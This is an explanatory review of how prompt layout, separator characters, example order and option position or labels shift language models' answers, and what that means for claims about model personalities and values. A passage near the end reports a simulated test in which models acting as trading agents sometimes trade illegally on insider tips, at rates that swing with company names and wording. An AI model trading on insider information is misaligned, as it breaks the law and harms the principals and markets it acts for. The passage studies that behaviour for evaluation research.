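# Prompt Format and Answer Order as a Problem for Claims About Language Models' Traits and Values

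## What it means to say that a language model has a trait or a value

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since at least 2022, researchers have given these models personality questionnaires, opinion surveys and moral dilemmas, and have published the results as descriptions of the models themselves, for example that a model is agreeable, leans to the left, or values one life above another. Auditors use these descriptions to judge whether a model is safe, and social scientists rely on them when they use models in place of human respondents. A model's answers often depend not only on what a question asks, as these descriptions assume, but also on details of layout that a human reader would hardly notice.

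In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 value dilemmas and asked them to answer with a single letter, A or B. One dilemma set fairness against what they call the "aggregate", presumably the greatest total benefit. The fair option was labeled A in 20 trials and B in another 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. A researcher who ran only the first arrangement would report that the model puts the aggregate above fairness, and one who ran only the second would report the reverse. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, changed its letter when the labels were swapped and picked the fair option in 93% of its answers.

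The dilemmas were in Korean, and Won and colleagues sent them to the Anthropic models through a subscription command-line client. When they sent the dilemmas directly to Opus 4.8, the model kept to one letter on 39% of them, down from 61% through the client. So whether a model keeps to one letter depends partly on the model and partly on how the prompt reaches it.

### How a model produces an answer

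A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, single characters or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model generates text one token at a time. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling step picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Because the pick is partly random, the same prompt can lead to different replies.

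A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks a token. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Suppose "A" has probability 0.6 and "B" has 0.4. At temperature 1 the program prints "A" in about 60 trials of 100, at temperature 0.5 in about 69, and at 0.01 in practically all of them. A low temperature therefore makes answers repeatable and makes a slight tendency look like a strong one.

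Researchers handle this variation in two ways. Won and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each dilemma and counted them. Wasson and colleagues skipped the sampling step and read the probabilities directly, which are the same each time for an identical prompt. This second method captures only the first token, before the model has written out any reasoning, and it cannot be used on systems such as Claude whose providers do not release the probabilities.

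A "base" model, which has had only its first round of training, continues documents. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave base models a personality questionnaire, and the models wrote more questions instead of answering. Instruction tuning then trains a model to respond, using requests paired with suitable replies. Developers use the term "post-training" for instruction tuning together with later training on judgements of which replies are better. Because the base models didn't answer the questionnaire, Gupta and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training.

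### From answers to scores

The most common instrument from human psychology is the Likert item, a statement that the respondent rates on an ordered scale, such as 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A Big Five inventory is a long list of these items that scores the respondent on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Gupta and colleagues used the IPIP-300, a public inventory with 60 items for each trait.

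One agreeableness item on the questionnaire reads "Love to help others". In one of the three prompts that Gupta and colleagues compared, the model receives the line *Given a statement of you: "I love to help others."* and a request to choose how accurately the statement describes it. Five options follow, from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model then assigns each letter a probability of coming next. At the temperature Gupta and colleagues used, 0.01, the program prints the most likely letter, such as B for "Moderately Accurate".

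Standard scoring turns A into 5 and E into 1, so B becomes 4. Items on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait are reverse-keyed, so a B to "Use others for my own ends" would count as 2. The trait score is the average over all 60 items. Gupta and colleagues report that the ChatGPT of 2023 scored 3.72 on agreeableness with this prompt, and 3.08 with a prompt that numbered the options and phrased them a little differently. Tables of results list such scores without the letters, brackets and order of the options used in the prompt.

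A high score does not have to come from the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, distinguish the trait from response bias, which is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or with one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. Both make answers systematic, and only items on which the trait and the bias would lead to opposite answers can distinguish them.

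Another weakness of Likert items as a measure of values is that a respondent can rate honesty, loyalty and kindness all at 5. A forced choice prevents this by allowing only one of the listed options, with no neutral answer. Wasson and colleagues showed models two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, headed "Situation 1" and "Situation 2", and asked for the number of the worse one. They took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and divided each by their sum. If "1" had 0.72 and "2" had 0.24, the first situation would get a choice score of 0.75. The two tokens together held at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so this calculation leaves out very little. Seven moral principles make 21 pairs, and if the choices are consistent enough, the principles can be ranked by how many of the others each one beats.

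The same method can be used to ask a model about itself. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, told four models that a future update would improve one of two of their attributes and asked which one it should be. The 32 attributes form 496 pairs, and an attribute's score is the share of its 31 pairings that it wins. Honesty scored highest, averaging 84.3% across the models. Yazan showed each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two orders produced different winners. This was a sensible precaution, because swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% to 46.2% of decisive pairs, depending on the model.

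Larger studies often replace the simple count with a utility model, which gives each outcome a score u and predicts choices from differences between scores. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing x over y is 1/(1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))). *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds a constant to the difference to account for a tendency to choose the first or second option because of its position. Without such a term, or a design that balances positions, the scores can include part of this position effect.

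Researchers disagree about how much forcing a model to choose distorts the results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that it is hard to infer which good things a model ranks higher unless they conflict, but that offering just two options makes answers highly sensitive to framing. According to the review in *GYROval* (2026), some studies found that models' apparent values came closer to random answers after correction for order and labels, while another found that cultural leanings grew stronger when models could answer freely.

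### Whose trait it would be

A persona-level attribution is a claim that a model, or the character it presents, has a lasting trait, value or preference. The distinction between model and character matters because the word "I" in a chatbot's reply does not always refer to the same thing. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that it may refer to a model, a service, a character, a session or a conversational role. For measurement, there are three candidates for what it refers to.

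A trait could belong to the trained model, meaning the fixed numerical weights that turn any text into probabilities for the next token. Such a trait would have to show in every voice the model produces. According to the simulator view, a pretrained model has no single voice. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes it as generating a set of characters, or simulacra, "in superposition".

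The default assistant is the character that replies when nobody has specified another. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) attributes this character and its propensities mainly to post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that base models wrote as helpful human types when researchers steered them toward the assistant by adding a chosen direction to their internal activity. This suggests that post-training builds on characters already present in the training text.

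A prompt can also set up a character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured preferences between tasks for the assistant and for several characters, among them "Aura", an AI whose prompt declares that rote formatting work diminishes it. If Aura ranks philosophy above formatting, that is evidence about how well the model follows the description, but poor evidence about the assistant. The assistant condition had no persona prompt. In one model, adding "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the results (a correlation of 0.975), so omitting the persona prompt seems a fair way to measure the default character.

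In practice, a model playing a character mixes the character's tendencies with its own. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed models in story worlds made from books and scripts, and compared what each model did with and without a character to play. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. When they differed, the model was more cautious than the character.

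Much disagreement in the literature comes from shifting between these subjects. Yazan reads the rankings as stated preferences of the assistant persona, while Meyer and colleagues treat each model as one respondent in its default state but concede that what counts as a "model individual" remains open. A finding that a model answers differently as Aura is evidence against a trait of the trained model, but not against a trait of the default assistant. Philosophers also dispute whether characters exist at all. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that they do, and that it can be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. The measurements do not depend on the outcome of this dispute, since a trait in the sense used here need only be a stable pattern of behaviour.

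### How much a claim asserts

Whichever subject a researcher has in mind, a claim about it can assert more or less. Four claims of rising strength often appear under the same words:

1. The model gave this answer.
2. The model tends to give this answer on this test.
3. The model tends to give an answer with the same content across formats.
4. The model will act accordingly.

On the fairness dilemma, Opus 4.8's 20 answers of "B" in one arrangement show that it tends to choose the aggregate on that version of the test. Its 20 answers in the other arrangement refute the claim that it does so across formats. Fable 5 passed the swap, which is some support for a preference across formats, but the swap is only one kind of format change.

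However regular a model's choices are within one test, they support a claim only about that test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utility models fitted to the choices of seven language models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. This is excellent evidence of a tendency on the test, but the same study reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* comes closer to measuring behaviour by making a model carry out whichever task it picks. Most value tests do not do this. Won and colleagues state that they measured what a model reports it would choose, not what it does.

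Saying that a model's persona has a trait requires at least the claim that the trait holds across prompt formats. According to Meyer and colleagues, a profile that comes from a trait recurs across items, framings and tasks, while a profile with another source can change depending on how the questions are asked.

### Invariance

An answer is invariant if its content stays the same when only features irrelevant to the question's meaning change. If two options swap places, a model that responds to content must change the letter it picks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests this by measuring the share of mirrored pairs in which a model picks the same slot twice.

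The requirement also applies to probabilities. If a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.83 when A stands for one of two answers, it should give A about 0.17 when the answers are swapped. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that in one case from a social bias test, a model called Laya gave A a probability of 0.83 when A meant "poor people" and 0.84 when A meant "rich people".

How strict the test is depends on what has to stay the same. If only the likelier of two options has to stay the same, a model fails when an option's probability shifts from 0.55 to 0.45 but passes when it shifts from 0.95 to 0.70, which is a larger change. Gupta and colleagues compared whole sets of item scores and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

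Some changes to a prompt do not alter what a competent reader takes the question to be: an extra space or line break, a bracket in place of an equals sign, capitals or lower case, letters or numbers as labels, and the order of the options. Such changes should not affect the answer, though people do not always meet this standard. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which human personality scores held up when the scale was reversed, but Wasson and colleagues note that human moral judgements shift with the order of the scenarios.

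Other changes to a prompt may alter the question itself. Paraphrases vary in how closely they preserve meaning. Gupta and colleagues treat three prompts as equivalent, but one asks how accurately a statement describes the respondent, while another asks how much a described person is like the respondent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that the deployment context shifts a model's preferences between countries, but this is not necessarily an error, because a new role can be a good reason for a new answer. Translation can change connotations. Won and colleagues found that moving from Korean to English changed choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) asks the model to reason first in an otherwise similar forced-choice prompt, which gives the model more text to work from before it answers. When a person changes an answer on reflection, the change does not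 show that the first question was badly worded.

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues advised against measuring language models with self-assessment tests, using a version of this argument. If a model has a trait or a value, the answers that express it should stay the same when the question is changed in ways that don't affect its meaning. Language models' answers often change in such cases, so claims about a model's persona that rest on those answers are unsupported.

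## How spacing, separators and example order change a model's answers

Researchers first measured the effects of layout on questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a film review is positive. If accuracy differs between two layouts of the same questions, something other than the questions has affected the model's answers or the scoring. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches for the layouts of a given task that produce the highest and lowest accuracy.

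### FormatSpread

The program needs a rule for when two prompts have the same meaning, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar by hand. Its basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. A spacer, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style (A, 1 or I) and a wrapper such as round or square brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. The program may change "Passage" to "PASSAGE" but not to "Text", because a synonym might change the meaning. Further rules exclude layouts that people are unlikely to write.

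FormatSpread then draws formats at random from the equivalents of a task's original format. In the main experiment it drew ten for each of 53 tasks and tested each format on up to 1,000 questions. The worked examples in the prompt and their order stayed fixed. The spread is the gap between the extremes:

spread = highest accuracy among the sampled formats − lowest accuracy among them

If the ten formats score between 52% and 70%, the spread is 18 points. Testing hundreds of formats in full would take too much computation, so for larger searches the program uses Thompson sampling. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws one plausible accuracy per format, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates the estimate. Half of the tests go to finding the best format this way, and the other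 half to finding the worst.

One task shows the model a short passage and asks whether it involves a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Two equivalent formats of this task, with {} for the text, are:

```
passage:{}
 answer:{}
```

```
passage {}
 answer {}
```

LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, scored 82.6% on a task with four kinds of stereotype when the prompt used spaces, and 4.3% when colons replaced them and nothing else changed. In both cases it saw one worked example before each question. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so at 4.3% the model was consistently favoring wrong categories. In another task, adding one space after each double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%.

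These are extreme cases. The median spread was 7.5 points, although a fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A spread cannot shrink as more formats are tested, so spreads from ten formats and from 320 are not comparable.

No layout was good for every model. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time. In three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, which can happen because a significance test accounts for the number of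 questions but not for the choice of format.

A space can matter partly because the model receives text as tokens, and a token often includes the space before a word. A different ending to the prompt can therefore change how the text is split into tokens. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested this on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One model with seven billion parameters solved between 0% and 34% of the problems, depending only on the whitespace and line breaks at the end of the prompt. The format also affects the model's internal state. Sclar and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before it answered to identify which of ten formats the prompt was in, with at least 98% accuracy.

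### The order of worked examples

A few-shot prompt shows several worked examples before the question. The order of the examples carries no information about the question, but two groups found in 2021 that it could determine whether a model did well or no better than chance. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues used film reviews, half positive and half negative. They chose ten sets of four examples and ran a small version of GPT-3 on every possible order of each set. Reordering alone could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

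Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others close to 50%. Good orders did not transfer between models. One that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. The largest GPT-3's accuracy barely changed with order on film reviews, but it still had a standard deviation of about seven points when the model sorted subjective from objective sentences.

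Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases:

- **Majority-label bias.** The model repeats the answer that is most frequent among the examples. In a test of factual recall, half of its answers copied one of the four example answers, when only a quarter should have.
- **Recency bias.** Answers near the end of the prompt have more influence. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
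- **Common-token bias.** The model favors words that are frequent in its training text. When it sorted articles into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The biases tend to shift all of a model's answers in the same direction, which suggested a correction that Zhao and colleagues call contextual calibration. The researcher replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the model's probabilities. With one prompt, the model rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. The correction divides each later probability by the matching figure for the empty input:

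score(answer) = p(answer | question) / p(answer | "N/A")

Suppose the model then rates a real review 60% likely to be positive and 40% likely to be negative. Dividing these by the earlier probabilities gives scores of 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is negative. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but Lu and colleagues found that large differences between example orders remained after calibration.

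### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The figures so far come from older models, GPT-3 (2020) and LLaMA-2 (2023). Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, ran a similar test on newer models with an even smaller change. They kept the questions and examples the same and varied only the single character that separates one example from the next, trying 30 different characters. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

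| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7–52.0% | 41.9–47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8–60.2% | 59.2–69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5–65.0% | 47.0–48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2–80.2% | 67.2–69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0–78.6% | not reported |

The effect depends heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B's score varied by 23 points on MMLU and by less than two on ARC-Challenge. The GPT-4o figure depends on an unusually low score, with a question mark as the separator, that was about four standard deviations below the model's average of 69.3%. Most separators lowered the score much less. On a third test, of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 29.9% to 57.8% when the prompt stated which character separated the examples. The model seems to have difficulty partly because it doesn't recognize where one example stops and the next begins.

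Example order still matters, though its effect looks smaller in newer results. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten orders of each of ten example sets on open models with up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5. Reordering the examples produced an average standard deviation of about 2.0 points, while changing the examples themselves produced 2.3. If the accuracies were roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.0 points would mean a gap of about six points between the best and worst of ten orders. That is far below the 39-point gap from 2021, but the 2021 figure was an extreme case and the newer one is based on an average over many tasks. GPT-5-nano, the newest model in the study, was slightly more sensitive to order than average.

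Neither study included the largest commercial models of 2026, so the evidence that newer models are still sensitive to separators and example order comes mostly from small or open models.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model's measured accuracy also depends on the program that marks its answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from this marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates differ in layout, wording and the kind of reply they request. One asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". A scoring program that compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first word may then reveal little about the model's choice, because the reply should begin with "I". A program that searches for a fixed phrase can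 also miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

Hua and colleagues replaced these programs with a judge, a second language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply matches the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of the four open models also became far more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

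FormatSpread's results offer some support for this view. The stereotype figures above come from ranking the valid answers by probability. When Sclar and colleagues scored the same two formats by checking whether the written reply began with the correct answer, the one with colons scored higher, at 61.2% against 33.2%. Which format was better depended on the scoring method, but the choice of format made a large difference under both methods.

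Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, shows that scoring failures can greatly distort a model's results. He tested four models with five "wrappers", or instructions about the form of the answer. The average gap between the best and worst wrapper was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. When the instructions asked for JSON, a machine-readable data format, Phi-4 usually put code-formatting marks before its answer. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of these replies and marked the rest wrong. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, even though one wrapper asked for reasoning before the answer, so some replies were probably cut off. The low scores that resulted therefore reflect little of what the model would have answered.

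However, a model's answers can change with the template even when its average accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark replies to 50 questions per benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% of the questions received the same mark under all 12 templates. The model gave its most likely reply each time, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Average accuracy can stay level because answers that become right offset others that become wrong. The 52% may overstate the agreement, since two different wrong answers receive the same mark.

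Asking for a particular format can also make a model's answer worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to reply in JSON and three other formats. Open-weight models reasoned and wrote less well, and most of the lost accuracy came from the instruction itself. They recovered much of it when they answered freely first and reformatted the answer afterwards. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing, which is some reason to expect the newest commercial systems to be less affected by format requests.

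The scoring objection therefore holds for many of the largest accuracy spreads, particularly those that come from rigid matching. But a model may still answer the same question differently in different formats, and claims about traits depend on the answers themselves.

### Questions without a correct answer

When a format change lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%, a researcher can see that something has gone wrong. A personality item has no correct answer, so the same disturbance changes the score without any sign of error. Gupta and colleagues obtained two different agreeableness scores from ChatGPT by using different prompts, and we can't tell from the scores which is closer to the truth, or whether a true score exists. If the two scores had come from two models, or from one model before and after an update, the difference could easily have passed for a finding about personality.

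Accuracy tests don't predict how large such shifts will be on a questionnaire. The effect varied widely in size between MMLU and ARC-Challenge even for the same model, and neither test resembles a questionnaire. A model probably shifts most easily when its probabilities for two answers are close, which may be common when it rates itself.

Some of these biases are more likely than others to affect personality tests. Majority-label and recency bias come from worked examples, which most personality tests do not include. They could still appear when a researcher asks all the items in a single conversation, because the model's earlier answers then act much like examples in the prompt. A model that happened to agree with the first few statements might go on agreeing. Common-token bias does not require examples and could favor a frequent word such as "agree" over a rarer one. The order and labels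 of the answer options add other biases, which a later section covers.

Contextual calibration is harder to justify for traits. A researcher could replace a statement such as "I love to help others" with "N/A", measure how strongly the model still agrees, and correct for it. But the correction assumes that a model with no statement to rate would choose every answer equally often. Higher accuracy showed that this assumption was useful for film reviews, but it can't be tested that way on a trait questionnaire, which has no correct answers.

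A judge model can identify which option a wordy reply selects, so that the reply isn't misread or discarded. But it cannot settle which of two different selections is right, because there is no reference answer. When the judge has to assess free text without a reference, its own prompt becomes another source of variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses, and then reworded the instructions. The majority verdict stayed the same on 8 of 10 questions for one model and 7 of 10 for the other. This is a very small sample, and *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that judges' verdicts also vary when the prompt is identical, so not every change is due to the wording.

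### From answers to conduct: the insider-trading test

The evidence so far concerns answers to questions. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, a blog post by Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, describes a test of how models act in a simulated scenario. In the scenario, taken from earlier work by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, a model acts as a trading agent for a company in financial trouble and receives a tip about an unannounced deal, which it can trade on illegally. Aithos wrote 36 versions of the scenario, ran each 300 times on seven models, and counted how often the model broke the law.

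Llama-3.3-70B's violation rate differed by 88.7 percentage points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring versions. Changing only the company's name moved the rate from 43.0% ("Meridian Partners") to 88.3% ("Phoenix Asset Management"). This gap is too large to be due to chance, because with 300 runs the margin of error on each rate is at most about six points.

Few of these changes were format changes in FormatSpread's sense. Aithos varied names, sentence structure, small numbers and punctuation, and also rewrote the whole scenario. Wording had the largest effect, but formatting also had a significant one. Some of the rewrites are not neutral. In one, the tip about a "surprise merger" becomes a tip about a "major acquisition", and the agent's name changes from Alpha to Gekko, the name of the corrupt financier in the film *Wall Street*. A model that trades more often as Gekko may be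 responding to a hint about its role. The effect of the company names is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that irrelevant details affect conduct.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B never traded on the tip in any version. This behavior held across changes in both wording and format, at least within this one scenario. The changes may still have affected these models, because a shift too small to produce a violation would leave the violation rate at zero.

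## Option position and option labels in multiple-choice questions

Personality items, value dilemmas and knowledge tests usually offer a fixed list of answers. Each answer has a place in the list and a label such as "A" or "1", and either can affect which answer a model picks. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its label. *ABCD* (2026) treats labels and order as separate settings of a multiple-choice test, alongside the worked examples and the rule for reading the answer. In most tests, though, A always comes first and B second, so a researcher who sees a model favor "A" can't tell which bias is responsible.

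### Telling the two biases apart

To separate the biases, a researcher moves the labels while the contents stay in place, then moves the contents while the labels stay. Two options, tea and coffee, have four arrangements. The last two columns show what two extreme models would choose.

| Arrangement | First line | Second line | Always picks "A" | Always picks the first line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
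| Original | A. tea | B. coffee | tea | tea |
| Labels swapped | B. tea | A. coffee | coffee | tea |
| Contents swapped | A. coffee | B. tea | coffee | coffee |
| Whole lines swapped | B. coffee | A. tea | tea | coffee |

The usual check is to swap the contents of the options. This reverses the choice of a model that follows letters and of one that follows position, so it reveals a bias without showing which kind it is. Swapping the labels reverses the choice only if the model follows letters, and swapping whole lines reverses it only if the model follows position. A model unaffected by letters or position would choose the same content in the original question and all three variations.

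### The dispute of 2023

Two groups studied the problem in 2023 and disagreed about which bias mattered more. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five question sets with three to five options per question. They reordered each question's options to find the best and worst accuracy each model could reach. On the logical deduction set, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 97.3%, and InstructGPT's from 24.6% to 98.7%. These ranges are outer limits because the search used the correct answers to choose each order, and an ordinary shuffle would not produce scores this extreme.

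Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right and also favors certain positions in the list. One order-sensitive question asks what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive". The gap between best and worst accuracy across orderings was larger on tests where the models made more errors, which fits the suggestion. In over 94% of the order-sensitive cases, the models also answered that more than one option was highly probable, but this is hard to interpret without the rate for other questions. Order mattered most when the top two options were first and last, and less when they were next to each other.

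Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. They moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B in the original order but three points lower when the correct answer was always A.

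Zheng and colleagues then tried to separate position bias from label bias. For each letter, they calculated recall, the share of questions with the correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of recall across the letters, which is zero if the model does equally well on all of them. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. When they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, a pure position bias would no longer favor any letter, yet the imbalance stayed almost the same, at 5.1 points. When they instead removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the imbalance fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias, which they call token bias, was the main cause.

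Zheng and colleagues also criticized Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for not testing the effect of the letters. The criticism is fair, because an experiment in which A always comes first cannot show that position, rather than the letter, is the cause. But Zheng and colleagues' own results are less uniform than their conclusion suggests. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced imbalance without letters, and in two LLaMA-2 models the imbalance grew slightly on two of the benchmarks, perhaps because the position and letter biases had partly canceled each other out. Removing the letters also changes the task. Without them, the researchers scored open models by comparing the probabilities of whole answers, which usually lowered accuracy, so some of the change in imbalance may come from the scoring.

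The dispute was still open in 2026, according to the review in *GYROval*. It describes a study in which 43 models favored "A" even when the options were in random order, and one by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose a single option slot up to 91.67% of the time. Brucks and Toubia varied five features of the prompt in all 32 combinations, and only pooling all 32 removed the bias. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not help in their study or in Zheng and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo.

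### PriDe, a correction that needs no correct answers

A simple remedy is to ask every question several times, rotating the contents so that each option appears once under each letter, and average the probabilities. With four options this costs four times as much. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to the product of two things:

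p(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content at that letter)

The prior is the model's tendency to choose that letter whatever it stands for. It includes any position bias, because letters and places move together in this method. PriDe estimates the prior and divides it out:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, for example 5%.
2. Ask each sampled question once per rotation, so that every content appears once under every letter.
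3. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every letter has now held every content, so the contents contribute the same amount to each average, and only the letters' priors differ.
4. Convert these averages back into probabilities that sum to one. This gives the prior for that question.
5. Average the priors over the sample.
6. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

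Suppose the priors for A to D are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and a new question yields probabilities of 0.40, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.08. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so the corrected answer is B instead of A. For the sampled questions, PriDe uses the average over the rotations directly.

The estimated priors changed little when Zheng and colleagues used between 2% and 20% of the questions, and they carried over reasonably well from one subject to another. The corrections mostly affected low-confidence answers.

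PriDe resembles contextual calibration but estimates the prior from real questions instead of an empty input, so it avoids the assumption that made contextual calibration hard to justify for traits. However, it assumes that the prior is much the same for every question, which may not be true.

### A model with two options

The effect of order on a preference is easiest to see with two options, x and y. Let v be the pull of the content, positive if it favors x, and let p be the pull of the first position. If the letters stay in place when the contents swap, p also includes the effect of the letters. The log-odds of choosing x are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of y. If the two pulls add, then:

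log-odds of x when it comes first = v + p

log-odds of x when it comes second = v − p

A log-odds value L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L). The model is more likely to choose x when L is positive and y when L is negative. Swapping the order therefore changes the more likely choice when p is larger than v in absolute value, because v + p and v − p then have opposite signs.

With v = 0.4 and no position effect, the model chooses x 60% of the time. The table shows what happens as p grows while v stays the same.

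| p | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% |

At p = 4 the average is almost 50%, so a real preference for x looks like indifference. Counterbalancing removes the first position's unfair advantage, but it also hides most of the preference. Yazan notes a similar effect in his attribute rankings, where ties pull a position-sensitive model's scores toward 50%.

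Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages avoids this. The average of v + p and v − p is v, and half their difference is p. At p = 4, the log-odds are 4.4 and −3.6, and their average is 0.4, which corresponds to the original 60%.

This works well when the researcher can read the model's probabilities. It often fails with sampled answers, because the log-odds are infinite if the model gives the same answer every time. At p = 4, a researcher who samples 20 answers in each order has about a 46% chance of seeing x every time it comes first and never when it comes second. Those counts look the same as position lock, in which a model returns the same letter after a swap, and they give no usable estimate of v.

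The average also recovers v only if the two effects add. Suppose a model gives an option's content less weight when the option comes second, so that v is 0.4 in one order and 0.1 in the other. With p = 1, the log-odds are 1.4 and −0.9, and their average is 0.25, which matches v in neither order. Two measurements are not enough to detect this problem, because some values of v and p always fit them exactly. The four arrangements of tea and coffee provide a check. If the average log-odds of the original and contents-swapped arrangements differs from the average of the other two, the effects of content, position and label do not simply add.

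*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses a similar model for choices between investment portfolios, with a constant for the advantage of the first option, labeled A. The study also lists the same portfolio under both labels, which sets v to zero, so any departure from 50% comes from position or label. Across its tests, the models ranked portfolios fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on the presentation. This instability was visible only when the models were nearly indifferent between two portfolios, as expected if an answer reverses only when p exceeds v.

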